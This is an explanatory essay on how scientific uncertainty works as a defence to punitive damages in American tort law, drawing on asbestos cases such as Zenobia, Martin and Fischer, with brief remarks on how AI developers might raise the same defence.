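# Scientific uncertainty as a defense to punitive damages, from asbestos to advanced AI

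## What must be proved to punish a company, and where does scientific uncertainty come in?

Punitive damages are money that an American civil court orders a defendant to pay, on top of compensation, as punishment and to deter others. Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. A company can owe compensation without having done anything shameful. To win punitive damages, a plaintiff must also prove something about the company's state of mind, which in most states means that it knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. Makers of asbestos, cigarettes, drugs and consumer products have answered that the science was unsettled when they sold the product, so they could not have known. Developers of advanced AI may give the same answer, since experts publicly disagree about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe.

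The same lawsuit, and often the same jury, can produce both compensatory and punitive awards. In the trial that led to the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Owens-Illinois, Inc. v. Zenobia* (1992), a Baltimore jury awarded $1.3 million in compensation against five companies to Louis Dickerson, a laborer who had developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, after working around asbestos at a shipyard and a steel mill. The jury also awarded punitive damages against three of the companies, the largest for $372,000.

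States differ on whether they allow punitive damages and whether they cap them. Bexis, a defense-side blogger on drug and device litigation, draws on a 2008 U.S. Supreme Court opinion to list seven states that generally refuse punitive damages. Shearer (2003), in *Punitive Damage Awards, Caps, and Standards*, a survey of malpractice law for the Connecticut legislature, found that about half of the jurisdictions that allowed punitive damages capped the amount.

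### The ladder of fault

American courts grade fault largely by the defendant's state of mind. Strict liability requires no fault, so the maker of a defective product owes compensation even if it took every care. Negligence, the lowest level of fault, is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Gross negligence is an extreme form of the same failure. Recklessness means taking a risk much greater than one that would make conduct negligent. Intent, the highest level, covers both wanting the harm and acting while knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow.

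A plaintiff can win compensation at any of these levels. Punitive damages usually require at least recklessness, though Shearer found a few states that allowed them for gross negligence. Companies rarely want to hurt their customers, so whether a company is punished in a product case depends mostly on what the court means by "reckless".

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American injury law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. It binds nobody until a court adopts it, but many courts have. Section 908 allows punishment for outrageous conduct, meaning conduct with an evil motive or with reckless indifference to the rights of others. Section 500 defines recklessness, and a comment to that section describes two mental states under the one name:

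- **Aware recklessness.** The person knows, or has reason to know, facts that create a high degree of risk to others, and deliberately goes ahead in conscious disregard of that risk or indifference to it.
- **Unaware recklessness.** The person has the same facts but does not appreciate how high the risk is, although a reasonable person would.

Suppose a laboratory tells a heater company that three heaters in fifty caught fire during testing. A manager who reads the report, understands that houses will burn and ships the heaters anyway is reckless and aware of the danger. Now suppose the manager instead decides that the technicians must have wired the units badly, and ships the heaters for that reason. If any sensible manager would have seen the danger, this is still recklessness under section 500, but the manager was unaware of the danger. The weaker and more contested the test results, the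 easier it is to believe that a manager honestly drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### Why many courts punish only the aware

The clearest statement of the rule comes from the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Martin v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1985), an insulation worker's claim against several asbestos makers. Justice Hutchinson's lead opinion held that a plaintiff can put punitive damages before a jury only if the defendant recklessly took a risk it was aware of. He explained in a footnote that punishment exists to deter, and people cannot be deterred from taking a risk they are unaware of.

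That argument is weaker than it looks, because punishing companies for missing obvious dangers also deters them by giving them a reason to look harder. The footnote also has a qualification that helps plaintiffs, which is that jurors may consider how serious the possible harm was when they decide whether the defendant grasped the risk, since people are more likely to notice a risk of something terrible.

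Only one other justice joined Hutchinson's reasoning, so it lacked a majority. Justice McDermott, writing for himself and one colleague, agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning. He wrote that Pennsylvania had long treated a person as wanton for ignoring a risk so obvious that he must have been aware of it, and that a court had approved punitive damages against a drunk driver on that basis. The lead opinion has nonetheless lasted. As Bexis notes, the Pennsylvania court quoted its account of the two mental states in *SHV Coal*, a 1991 commercial case.

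A better argument for the rule is that it gives companies fair warning. The Supreme Court of Maryland complained that words like "wanton", "reckless" and "gross" gave juries so little guidance that similar facts produced different verdicts. Companies could not tell in advance which decisions would expose them to punishment, and some might abandon useful work as a result. If punishment requires awareness, a company at least knows that it must act when its people recognize a serious danger.

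### Maryland's stricter rule

Maryland set a stricter standard. The trial judge in Dickerson's case told the jury it could punish for "implied malice", meaning extreme recklessness and utter disregard for the rights of others. The state's high court rejected that test. It held that the plaintiff in a product case must prove that the defendant had actual knowledge of the defect and the danger when the product left its control, and that it then consciously or deliberately disregarded the foreseeable harm. Constructive knowledge, meaning what the company should have known, is not enough, and neither is negligence, "no matter how gross, wanton, or outrageous". The court summarized the required conduct as a "bad faith decision" to market the product.

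The difference from Pennsylvania is partly one of object. Hutchinson's opinion in *Martin* asks about awareness of a *risk*, whereas the Maryland rule concerns knowledge of a *defect*. A company whose scientists think that a product may well be harmful is plainly aware of a risk. Whether it "knows" of a defect is less plain, and a company caught up in a live scientific dispute therefore has more room to argue in Maryland. (How probable the harm must be is a further question, on which states also differ.)

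A company might try to exploit such a rule by choosing not to find out whether its product is defective. The Maryland court addressed this in a footnote, saying that actual knowledge includes a "wilful refusal to know". This is willful blindness, which means believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. In the court's image, a company cannot shut its eyes or plug its ears when someone presents it with evidence of a defect.

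The footnote covers a company that already suspects the truth, but it does not clearly cover one that never commissioned the study that would have raised the suspicion. Taylor (1993) argued in *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis* that punitive damages law in general has this problem. If plaintiffs must prove knowledge, firms may skip safety research so that there is no knowledge to prove. Taylor proposed a legal privilege for a firm's internal safety reviews. This would encourage testing, but it would presumably also keep plaintiffs from seeing the documents that show what a company knew.

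Two Maryland judges wrote separately about how far the rule should go. Judge Bell would have kept punitive damages for recklessness. He imagined a repair crew that digs a hole over a burst hot-water pipe, sees young people playing baseball nearby, and leaves without marking the hole. An outfielder chasing a ball then falls in. Bell said the crew would escape punishment under the new law because it bore the players no ill will. His example is a stronger objection to the majority's rule for ordinary accidents, which requires an evil motive or something like it, than to its rule for products, which requires actual knowledge and deliberate disregard. A crew that saw both the hole and the players comes close to meeting the product test. Judge McAuliffe accepted that test, compared it to the state of mind that can support a murder conviction without an intent to kill, and suggested that it should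 also apply outside product cases.

### Clear and convincing evidence

The plaintiff must also prove all this to a higher standard than usual. Most civil claims require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not, which Shearer puts at 50.1 percent. The higher standard, clear and convincing evidence, requires a high probability or reasonable certainty. This is still less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, which only Colorado applied to punitive damages in 2003.

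The Maryland court adopted the clear-and-convincing standard in *Zenobia*, noting that eighteen states had already done so by statute and several others by judicial decision. It reasoned that punitive damages are a penalty, can do a defendant crippling harm, and carry a stigma, which Hawaii's high court, in a passage it quoted, had compared to that of a criminal conviction. The lead opinion in *Martin*, by contrast, declined to raise the burden of proof, reasoning that a strict definition of the conduct would work better. Shearer's 2003 table still listed Pennsylvania, Delaware, New Mexico and Vermont among the states that required only a preponderance of the evidence.

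The higher standard matters especially when the dispute is about what managers believed. Direct proof of belief is rare, so jurors infer it from memos, test reports and conduct. If jurors think it 60 percent likely that the managers understood the danger, they should find that the managers knew under a preponderance standard, but refuse to punish under the clear-and-convincing standard. A defendant can therefore avoid punitive damages by showing enough real scientific doubt to keep jurors from finding it highly probable that its managers knew, even if the jurors still think they probably did.

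Judges enforce the standard at several points:

- **Before the verdict.** A trial judge can keep the punitive claim from the jury. The judge in *Martin* did this, on the ordinary standard of proof, and the jury awarded $67,000 in compensation and nothing more.
- **After the verdict.** The judge can enter judgment notwithstanding the verdict, a ruling that no reasonable jury could have reached that result on the evidence.
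- **On appeal.** Higher courts repeat the check. They ask whether a rational jury could have found the required state of mind with the required degree of confidence, and do not simply substitute their own view of the facts.

An appeal court that finds only that the jury heard the wrong legal test will usually order a new trial. Owens-Illinois got that result in *Zenobia*, though the trial judge first had to decide whether the evidence justified sending the claim to a jury. If the evidence is insufficient, the court reverses the award without ordering a new trial. In *ACandS, Inc. v. Godwin* (1995), which arose from a consolidation of 8,555 asbestos claims, the jury had ordered one company to pay $1.50 in punitive damages for every dollar of its share of compensation, and another to pay 35 cents. The Supreme Court of Maryland upheld the compensation with one exception and struck out the punitive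 awards for insufficient evidence. The following year, in *Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp. v. Garrett*, Maryland judges affirmed all the compensation but reversed the one punitive award because the plaintiffs lacked clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. So a plaintiff can show that a company sold a dangerous product without proper warning, persuade a jury to punish it, and still lose the punitive award because there is too little proof of what the company knew.

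### State of the art

Lawyers call the scientific and technical knowledge available when a product was sold the "state of the art". This differs from industry practice at the time, because an entire industry can lag behind the science. In a state-of-the-art defense, the defendant argues that the danger was not known, or not established, when it acted. The defense appears in both parts of a case and serves a different purpose in each.

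In the compensation part, the question is what the maker *should* have known. Most courts hold that a seller owes compensation for failing to warn only if the danger was known or discoverable at the time. They credit every manufacturer with the knowledge of an expert in its field, whether or not anyone at the company had read the literature. In *Zenobia*, a physician, Dr. Schepers, testified that about fifty medical articles on the dangers of asbestos existed in 1930 and nearly a thousand by 1960. The court also allowed testimony from a Johns-Manville medical director as evidence against Owens-Illinois, a different company, because it helped show what experts could have found out.

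New Jersey tried doing without the state-of-the-art defense in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). The state's Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that nobody could have known of the danger to the workers, but still held the asbestos makers liable. It reasoned that the defense addresses whether a defendant was at fault, which is irrelevant to strict liability. It also reasoned that the makers and their customers could bear the cost of injuries better than the victims because they could spread it. The court added that the state of knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so a company should not benefit from ignorance it helped to create. It also doubted that juries could follow experts in the history of science arguing over what someone might have discovered in a given year.

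The New Jersey Supreme Court drew back within two years, in *Feldman v Lederle* (1984), which concerned Declomycin, an antibiotic that discolored teeth. The manufacturer said it had not known of the side effect when it issued its literature. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Feldman v. Lederle Labs*, the company began receiving complaints from doctors in mid-1963 and added a warning by the end of that year. The decision let courts in warning cases once again consider whether the manufacturer had acted reasonably, given the knowledge available at the time.

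The California Supreme Court adopted the majority position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), allowing a defendant to show that a risk was "neither known nor knowable" with the science of the day. But the court added an example. A manufacturer whose own tests contradict the findings of other scientists, and who reasonably decides that no warning is needed, might escape a negligence claim. Under strict liability, it still owes compensation if the scientific community knew of the danger, because users are entitled to decide for themselves whether to take the risk. Expert disagreement is therefore a rather weak defense against compensation claims, at least once a danger counts as known.

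For punitive damages in Maryland, the question changes to what the company actually knew. For compensation, one asbestos company's knowledge could be evidence against another, and the *Zenobia* court explained why by quoting a federal court's remark that "the actual knowledge of an individual manufacturer is not the issue." An alarming medical article helps a plaintiff seeking punitive damages only if someone at the company read it or otherwise learned what was in it, and understood what it meant for the product. In *Martin*, an industry health foundation had sent abstracts of medical articles to its member companies, including several defendants. Hutchinson thought that failing to warn despite access to such literature might amount to negligence but did not prove a culpable state of mind.

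In the punitive case, the general state of knowledge is still circumstantial evidence of what the company knew. If every specialist in a field recognized a danger, it is hard to believe that a company employing such specialists was ignorant of it, though the claim is more believable if the specialists were split. Evidence from inside the company can outweigh this. Dr. Schepers, for instance, also testified about experiments on asbestos products that he had carried out for Owens-Illinois itself. Any results that reached the company would be far stronger evidence of its actual knowledge than the published articles he counted.

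### Three forms of the defense

Companies that plead scientific uncertainty may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence and fail for different reasons.

The asbestos makers in *Beshada* argued that no one knew or could have known of the danger when they sold their products, and that American doctors recognized a hazard from asbestos insulation only in the 1960s. If true, this defense defeats punitive damages, and in most states it also defeats a compensation claim for failure to warn. Because it is a claim about the history of science, plaintiffs can challenge it with journals from the period. A federal trial judge in Texas had already concluded that the asbestos industry could be held to have known of the danger from the mid-1930s.

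**Experts disagreed.** A company making this defense concedes that there was evidence of danger but says the evidence had not settled the matter. In *Martin*, a 1946 survey of workers who installed asbestos pipe covering on ships had concluded that the occupation was not dangerous, while a study of insulation workers that Dr. Irving Selikoff presented in 1964 found that they did face health risks. Dr. Thomas Mancuso, testifying for the plaintiff, rejected the 1946 conclusion and said that physicians had observed the disease in insulation workers long before Selikoff's study, but he conceded that no reports showing the risk to them were available until 1962 or 1963. A company that had read all of this could honestly have been unsure, but disagreement among outside experts does not prove that it was. If the company's own scientists had privately accepted the finding of danger, outside experts'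 doubts would not change what the company knew.

**We believed in good faith that exposure was safe.** This defense can work even if the substance was widely known to be dangerous, because the company denies only that it saw a danger in its own product or at the doses its users received. The *Beshada* defendants said that people had thought the risk was confined to textile mills, where workers breathed far more asbestos dust than in shipyards. The belief can be wrong, and under the Pennsylvania and Maryland rules it can even be unreasonable, because an honest but foolish belief is unaware recklessness at worst. Hutchinson quoted a 1976 federal decision about a surgical instrument that had burned a physician's cornea. The federal court said that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger and that a jury could have found it grossly negligent, but that the evidence did not show it had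 fully realized the risk. The belief must be sincere, however, and a company that avoided inquiry because it feared the answer cannot claim it. A defendant who pleads good faith can therefore expect its files to be searched for what its managers had read and what they wrote to one another about it.

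## Must the company know that harm is likely, or only that it is possible?

Suppose a drug company's files contain a memo in which a staff scientist puts the chance of a fatal reaction at 1 in 50. The managers who read it cannot claim they knew of no danger, but they can still say they thought any given patient was unlikely to die. Whether that answer protects them depends on how probable a harm must be before ignoring it amounts to conscious disregard. American courts have described this threshold in many ways and have never agreed on a number.

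### From "could cause" to "substantially certain"

In California, a plaintiff who cannot show that the company meant to injure anyone must prove "despicable" conduct and a willful, conscious disregard of safety. In *Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson* (2019), the California Court of Appeal repeated the usual test for conscious disregard, which is that the company was aware of the "probable dangerous consequences" of its conduct and willfully failed to avoid them. Eva Echeverria had used talcum powder for decades and blamed it for her ovarian cancer. The court accepted that jurors could infer that the manufacturer, faced with the possibility that talc caused the disease, had worked only to avoid that conclusion. It still upheld the trial judge's decision to strike out a $7 million punitive award, because knowing of a possibility was not enough and nobody had conclusive evidence that talc was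 to blame.

Shearer summarizes Minnesota's statute as requiring a "high probability of injury" that the defendant consciously or intentionally disregarded. Bexis collected the wording used in about thirty jurisdictions, and it varies a good deal. In North Carolina the conduct need only be "reasonably likely" to injure someone. New York requires a risk that made harm "highly probable", and Vermont requires knowledge that the harm was "substantially certain". Wisconsin also uses "substantially certain", but in the passage Bexis quotes, the phrase applies to the disregard of the plaintiff's *rights*. A company that hides a small risk from patients could be quite certain it is overriding their right to choose, even if it expects almost all of them to live.

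The Restatement (Second)'s phrase "high degree of risk" is looser, because "risk" can cover the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood. The first edition, in 1934, defined recklessness by a "high degree of probability" of substantial harm. The second edition replaced this with a risk substantially greater than one that would make conduct negligent, although a comment still refers to a "strong probability" of harm.

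*The Wreckage of Recklessness* (Rapp 2008), a law professor's survey of the case law, found that courts had largely failed to say how much risk is enough to make conduct reckless. In 1984, Maryland's high court found it enough that a defendant knew his actions "could cause" harm, but in a 1985 case it spoke of near-certain harm. An Ohio court defined reckless conduct by the "strong probability of harm that recklessness entails", which is circular.

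Bexis, who writes for the defense side, lists cases in which judges compared the wording of the legal standard with actual injury rates. In *Toole v. McClintock* (1993), a federal appeals court applying Alabama law threw out a punitive award against a maker of breast implants. Slightly under 1 percent of the implants ruptured, and Alabama required that injury be likely or probable. A federal judge in Alabama followed that decision in 2011 in a case about a Wyeth drug that had caused invasive breast cancer in an additional 0.42 percent of its users. But in 2009 another federal appeals court, applying Arkansas law, had held that a jury could consider punitive damages on the same evidence. In 1991 that same appeals court had refused to let a jury award punitive damages against the maker of a machine that had injured 16 people in a similar way, or about 1 for every 2,400 of the 39,000 machines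 in use.

Drunk driving is hard to fit into this analysis because courts readily call it reckless, usually without looking at the odds, and the odds of injury on any one trip are low. Americans made between 809 million and a billion car trips a year within two hours of drinking, according to survey figures that Rapp cites. Crashes involving alcohol injured about 254,000 people a year, which works out to roughly 0.03 percent per trip. That figure understates the danger from a driver who is actually drunk, since many of those trips presumably followed a single glass of wine. But even a figure ten times higher would be well below the 1 percent that failed in *Toole*.

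### When the harm is cheap to avoid

A likely explanation is that the drunk driver could have called a cab. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm makes the ease of avoiding a risk part of the definition of recklessness. Under the 2005 final draft, which Rapp reproduces, a person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same position. The burden of taking a precaution must also have been so slight, relative to the magnitude of the risk, that failing to take it was "a demonstration of the person's indifference". The section sets no minimum probability of harm.

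Henderson and Twerski (2001), who had drafted the American Law Institute's volume on products liability, approved of this approach in an earlier draft in *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*. In their view, a reckless person is callous because he knows that the danger is gratuitous, meaning that he could remove it at little cost and does not bother. They recognized that taking even a "relatively smallish" risk could then count as reckless. They doubted that it always should, so they proposed requiring that the risk at least be "significant".

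Rapp predicted that many courts would not accept the new definition. He argued that someone who skips a very cheap precaution against a very small danger is wasteful, but not immoral in the way that recklessness usually implies. The definition also poses a problem for punitive damages because it covers people who miss a risk that would be obvious to others, and Pennsylvania and Maryland do not award punitive damages against such people. The drafters themselves suggested that recklessness might need a separate definition for punitive damages.

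### The chance of harm and the proof of belief

The plaintiff must prove that the company believed the chance of its product causing the harm was at least the minimum that the state's formula requires. The clear-and-convincing standard sets how confident the court must be that the company believed this, not how likely the harm must be.

If a man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, explains the odds to a camera and fires at a stranger, *p* is about 17 percent and *c* is close to 100 percent. Nobody would excuse him on the ground that a 17 percent chance of death is not clear and convincing. A company makes the same mistake if it argues that the standard of proof is not met because experts gave only a 40 percent chance that its drug was harmful. California's statute applies the standard to the jury's finding of malice, fraud or oppression, which concerns the company's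 conduct and state of mind.

How high must *c* be? In the survey reported in *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, state and federal trial judges placed six legal standards on a scale from 0 to 100. *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) traced the idea of treating many legal phrases as burdens of proof to Judge Weinstein, a federal trial judge in New York. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Weinstein had to decide at a sentencing hearing whether a defendant belonged to an organized crime family. He ruled that the government's evidence was "clear, unequivocal and convincing" and that the probability was "at least 80%". The appeals court quoted that finding in *U.S. v. Fatico* and affirmed.

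Weinstein listed "clear, unequivocal and convincing" as a separate standard, between clear and convincing evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If 80 percent satisfied him on that standard, it should also be enough for clear and convincing evidence, which must require more than 50 percent. The calculations below set the threshold for clear and convincing evidence at 75 percent.

### Two drugs

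Suppose two companies each sell a drug to 100,000 patients. The first has the memo that estimates a 1-in-50 chance of a fatal reaction, so it should expect about 2,000 deaths. Scientists are still arguing about the second company's drug. Experts give a 40 percent chance that it does any harm at all, and if it does, it kills an extra 1 patient in 1,000. The overall risk to each patient is 0.4 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 2,500. The expected number of deaths is therefore 40, but the actual number will be either about 100 or zero, depending on whether the drug is harmful.

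The table applies the wording of each formula to these invented cases. The results for the Restatement (Third) assume that the company left off a warning label that would have cost almost nothing.

| Formula | The 1-in-50 drug | The disputed drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Probable dangerous consequences" (California) | Met only if jurors may count deaths across all patients | Not met |
| "High probability of injury" (Minnesota) | Met only if jurors may count deaths across all patients | Not met |
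| "High degree of risk" (Restatement Second) | Probably a question for the jury | Doubtful |
| Slight burden compared with the risk (Restatement Third) | Met | Arguable |

For the 1-in-50 drug, a lot depends on whether jurors consider one patient or all of them. Any single patient will probably survive, but many will almost certainly die. The court in *Toole* looked at the rate per implant. Henderson and Twerski defend a similar approach to intentional harm. Their example is a baseball player who knows he will hit some spectators with foul balls over a season but does not intend to hit anyone with a given swing. Otherwise, every large manufacturer would "intend" the injuries that even a well-designed product causes once enough people use it. Their argument concerns intent, so it applies most directly in states that require substantial certainty. It is less persuasive where the standard is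 conscious disregard, because a manager who expects 2,000 deaths and says nothing is disregarding people's safety, even if he cannot name the victims.

Counting across all patients does not help the plaintiff suing over the disputed drug, because the chance that it will kill even one patient is still only about 40 percent, which is less than "probable".

The two cases also differ in how easily the plaintiff can prove what the managers believed. With the 1-in-50 drug, the memo makes *c* high unless the managers had some reason to distrust its author, and the only dispute is whether 2 percent is enough. With the disputed drug, the managers might have sided with the worried experts or with the relaxed ones. Suppose that a state would punish a company for ignoring a risk of 1 in 5,000. The managers believed the risk was that high only if they thought the drug was at least 20 percent likely to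 be harmful. If jurors are 60 percent sure that the managers thought so, the punitive claim fails at the assumed standard of 75 percent, even though the experts' own estimate was twice what the plaintiff needed. Scientific disagreement therefore helps the company both by lowering the estimated risk and by making the managers' beliefs harder to prove.

A warning label that the company hasn't printed changes neither probability, so under the California and Minnesota formulas its low cost is at most a sign of the company's attitude. Under the Restatement (Third), that low cost can decide the case. Suppose the label would cost $50,000 and help doctors catch a quarter of the fatal reactions in time. For the disputed drug, it would save 10 lives on average, at $5,000 each, and a company that refused to spend the money would look indifferent.

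The company's best answer is that a warning can itself do harm. Suppose the drug also saves 1 in 500 of the people who take it, and the label frightens 5,000 patients into giving it up. Ten of them will die without it, which cancels the benefit of the warning. This is a good defense only if the company did the calculation before deciding to leave the label off, rather than after the lawsuit began, because the issue is what its managers believed when they made that decision.

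### What severity changes

A risk of death deserves more attention than an equal risk of a rash, but courts account for severity in different ways. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Martin* treated severity as evidence that the defendant noticed the risk. On that view, severity raises *c* but does not change *t*. A jury may be more willing to believe that managers noticed a 1-in-2,500 chance of death than the same chance of a headache, but it must still decide whether 1 in 2,500 is a high degree of risk.

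In Texas, by contrast, a smaller chance of harm can be enough if the harm would be worse. The state's high court required an "extreme degree of risk" in 1994 and told courts to consider both the "probability and magnitude" of the potential harm. Pennsylvania's high court seems to have reasoned similarly in a 1981 criminal case that Bexis cites. It found the necessary high degree of risk where a man had aimed a gun at someone without being certain that it was unloaded.

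Courts may also require the threatened harm to reach a minimum severity. Rapp describes a Massachusetts case in which a cyclist fell after hitting an uncovered drain in a badly lit tunnel. The park authority knew about the poor lighting and visibility and, on the cyclist's evidence, had taken no precautions. The state's high court still found no recklessness, because the danger was a "simple tripping hazard" and not a risk of death or grave injury. Under section 908 of the Restatement (Second), a jury that has decided to punish may also consider the nature and extent of the harm when setting the amount.

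Still, a company can know of many deaths and avoid punitive damages. In *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2005), another Pennsylvania decision on Bexis's list, the evidence was that children playing with butane lighters caused 120 deaths a year. The court refused to allow punitive damages because the danger did not come from the intended use, the lighter met all safety standards, and weighing cost against extra safety features did not in itself make the company wanton. That last reason is in tension with the Restatement (Third), under which the comparison of cost and risk is central.

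### Companies that avoid finding out

Managers at the company with the disputed drug might cancel a study that would settle the argument. The doctrine of willful blindness targets such conduct, but it normally requires a belief that the fact is *probably* true. Managers who accept the experts' 40 percent estimate do not believe that the drug is probably harmful, so on a strict reading the doctrine does not cover them.

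Suppose instead that the managers privately think the drug is 70 percent likely to be harmful, but avoid finding out. A court could then treat them as knowing that it is harmful. In Maryland, where the plaintiff must prove knowledge of a defect, that could decide the case. In a state where the size of the risk matters, it changes little. The managers already believed that the risk to each user was 0.7 in 1,000. Treating them as certain raises it only to 1 in 1,000, because that is the risk to each user if the drug is harmful.

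A vague sense of danger usually does not count as suspicion. In a Maryland case that Rapp cites, the defendant knew that a tire had a hole in it but not that the steel belts inside had failed, and the court held that this knowledge was not enough for punitive damages. In a Tennessee case from Bexis's survey, a pharmacy chain knew that wrongly filled prescriptions can hurt people, but the federal appeals court held that punitive damages also required knowledge of the actual errors.

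Two of the formulas apply to slightly more conduct. Minnesota's statute, in Shearer's summary, covers intentional disregard as an alternative to knowledge, which should include managers who have the alarming facts and decline to think about them. Under the Restatement (Third), a plaintiff could argue that the canceled study was itself a cheap precaution. If it would have cost $2 million and the company would have acted on the result, it could have averted up to 40 deaths on average, at $50,000 each. The plaintiff would have to show only that the managers knew the question was open and that answering it was cheap, not that they secretly believed the worst.

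### A small chance of a very large harm

The formulas based on probability give their strangest results when the danger is a single disaster. With an ordinary drug, a small risk to each patient can add up to a near-certainty that someone will die, but there is no similar way to add up the risk of one explosion that would destroy a city. A company that knowingly ran a 1-in-10 risk of killing a million people, to save the price of a valve, would not have been aware of "probable" harm. Yet the expected death toll is 100,000, far more than for the 1-in-50 drug. Compensation would not deter the company much either, since it could not pay for a destroyed city and its owners can lose only what the company is worth. This is a strong argument for lowering the probability threshold when the possible harm is more severe. It is relevant to advanced AI, where some developers and outside experts describe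 a catastrophe of modest or disputed probability.

The main objection to punishing companies that knew only that harm was possible is that nearly every useful product carries a small, known chance of killing someone. Juries could then punish every carmaker and vaccine maker, and a finding of recklessness would no longer single out the callous. Also requiring that a cheap precaution was available answers most of this objection, because no cheap step removes the last of the danger from a good car. But it doesn't solve the problem of hindsight. After an accident, jurors see one danger and one cheap fix, while the managers may have faced a thousand remote dangers, each with its own cheap fix, and been unable to afford them all.

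Another difficulty is that very small probabilities are often guesses. If a disaster would kill a million people, a manager who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 should expect 1,000 deaths on average, and one who puts it at 1 in a million should expect one. Both may be sincere, and there may be no data to show which is right. The awareness requirement protects the more optimistic manager, because jurors who accept that he believed his figure cannot find that he knew of a high risk. The company most exposed to punitive damages is therefore one whose staff wrote down an alarming estimate and whose managers then skipped a cheap precaution. Punishing that company seems right, but it also gives other companies a reason not to record such estimates.

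## How did asbestos makers argue that the science was unsettled, and when did courts agree?

By the time asbestos cases reached juries, nobody could seriously argue that the mineral was harmless, so insulation makers disputed who was in danger and at what dose. They said that the early evidence concerned miners and factory workers who breathed large amounts of raw fiber, and that it had little bearing on the men who installed finished insulation and even less on people who worked nearby. Some courts accepted this argument, including one that did so after a jury had seen the manufacturer's papers and awarded punitive damages against it.

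### What scientists had reported, and when

The Supreme Court of Maryland reviewed the medical literature in *ACandS v. Godwin* (1995). American journals had carried articles on asbestosis since 1928, but the court found that until the late 1950s the widely read articles dealt mostly with people who handled raw asbestos in mines and factories, particularly textile factories. In Britain, a 1930 government survey had found asbestosis in 26 percent of 363 asbestos workers, and in 80 percent of those with at least 20 years in the industry. The link to cancer was less certain. In 1935 two doctors wrote about lung cancer in people with asbestos disease, but as late as 1946 a writer on occupational cancer said in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that the agent causing lung cancer in asbestos workers was still unknown.

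The industry's best evidence was the 1946 survey of shipboard pipe coverers that came up in *Martin*. Walter Fleischer and his colleagues X-rayed 1,074 workers, found asbestosis in three, and concluded that the job appeared to be "a relatively safe occupation".

Companies also relied on a recommended dust limit. In 1946 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, an association made up mainly of federal, state and local health officials, began recommending ceilings on workplace dust, called threshold limit values. For asbestos it chose five million particles per cubic foot of air. Air at that level does not look dusty, and an analysis of courtrooms in Rochester, New York, in 1935 had found 30 to 43 million. But the limit counted dust of every kind, so it was a crude guide to how much asbestos a worker was breathing. The association believed that nearly all workers could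 breathe air at its recommended limits day after day without harm, but it did not promise that the limits were safe for everyone. Its *Threshold Limit Values for 1958* (1958) told readers to use them as guides and not as "fine lines between safe and dangerous concentrations".

Dr. Irving Selikoff changed the argument by studying the installers themselves. His team examined 1,117 current and former members of the insulation workers' union in New York City and Newark. Selikoff, Lilis and Seidman, in *Predictive significance of parenchymal and/or pleural fibrosis for subsequent death*, date those examinations to 1963. A doctor who heard Selikoff's 1964 talk recalled that he had called his research the first "definitive" study of its kind. The X-ray results followed in December 1965:

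- Almost half of the men had signs of asbestosis.
- Of the 379 who had started work 10 to 19 years earlier, more than half still had normal X-rays, and only nine had more than minimal asbestosis.
- Of the 392 who had started more than 20 years earlier, the great majority had asbestosis.
- Ten men had lung cancer, and one had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung.

These figures suggest a problem with Fleischer's survey. The three men he found to have asbestosis had all covered pipes for more than 20 years. A low number of cases is reassuring about a disease that develops slowly only if many of the workers examined had been in the trade long enough to get it.

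Experts continued to disagree about how much exposure was safe. In August 1967 Dr. W. C. Cooper of the University of California told an industry committee that he had found signs of asbestosis in about a quarter of the West Coast insulation workers he had examined so far. Their average exposure was below the five-million limit, and he thought this cast doubt on the limit. In 1972, when the federal government issued its first permanent asbestos standard, the Secretary of Labor wrote that no one disputed that enough asbestos, breathed for long enough, caused asbestosis and cancer, but that there was still a dispute over the level below which exposure was safe.

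### Johns-Manville's letters

James Fischer handled raw asbestos at a New Jersey plant, bagging fiber and grinding ore, from 1938 to 1942 and again in 1945. Neither his employer nor its suppliers, Johns-Manville and Bell Asbestos Mines, warned him of any danger. A jury awarded him and his wife $91,000 in compensation and him $300,000 in punitive damages, of which Johns-Manville owed $240,000. A majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the award in *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986), in an opinion by Justice Clifford.

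Much of the proof came from the company's own answers in the lawsuit. Johns-Manville admitted that by the early 1930s it knew asbestosis occurred among mining, milling and manufacturing workers who breathed high levels of nearly pure fiber over long periods, and that in the early 1940s it knew excessive exposure was dangerous to industrial workers. From 1937 a research foundation sent it monthly digests of medical articles, and the digests in evidence covered eleven articles on the danger to workers' lungs. The company worded the first admission to exclude people who installed finished products. That did not help against Fischer, who had worked with ore and raw fiber much as the workers in the admission had, though for only about five years.

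Other papers showed what the company did with this knowledge. In November 1933 the executive committee of its board authorized the president to settle injury claims by former employees. The next month the company's representatives met officials of Raybestos-Manhattan, another large supplier, to discuss how the industry might reduce the risk to its workers. According to the minutes, they decided to continue, for the time being, "our past policy of keeping this matter confidential".

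The most damaging papers are known as the Sumner Simpson letters, after the president of Raybestos-Manhattan. Simpson had asked the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, not to publish articles on asbestosis. In 1935 she suggested to him that it might be time for a positive article on the industry's safety efforts. Simpson forwarded her letter to Vandiver Brown, the secretary of Johns-Manville, commenting that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed, and added that if the magazine did print something, its editors should use American rather than English data, because a Dr. Lanza had told him the disease was considerably milder in North America. In 1941 Brown wrote to Simpson that the editor would probably leave out a review of a book that apparently linked asbestos to lung disease.

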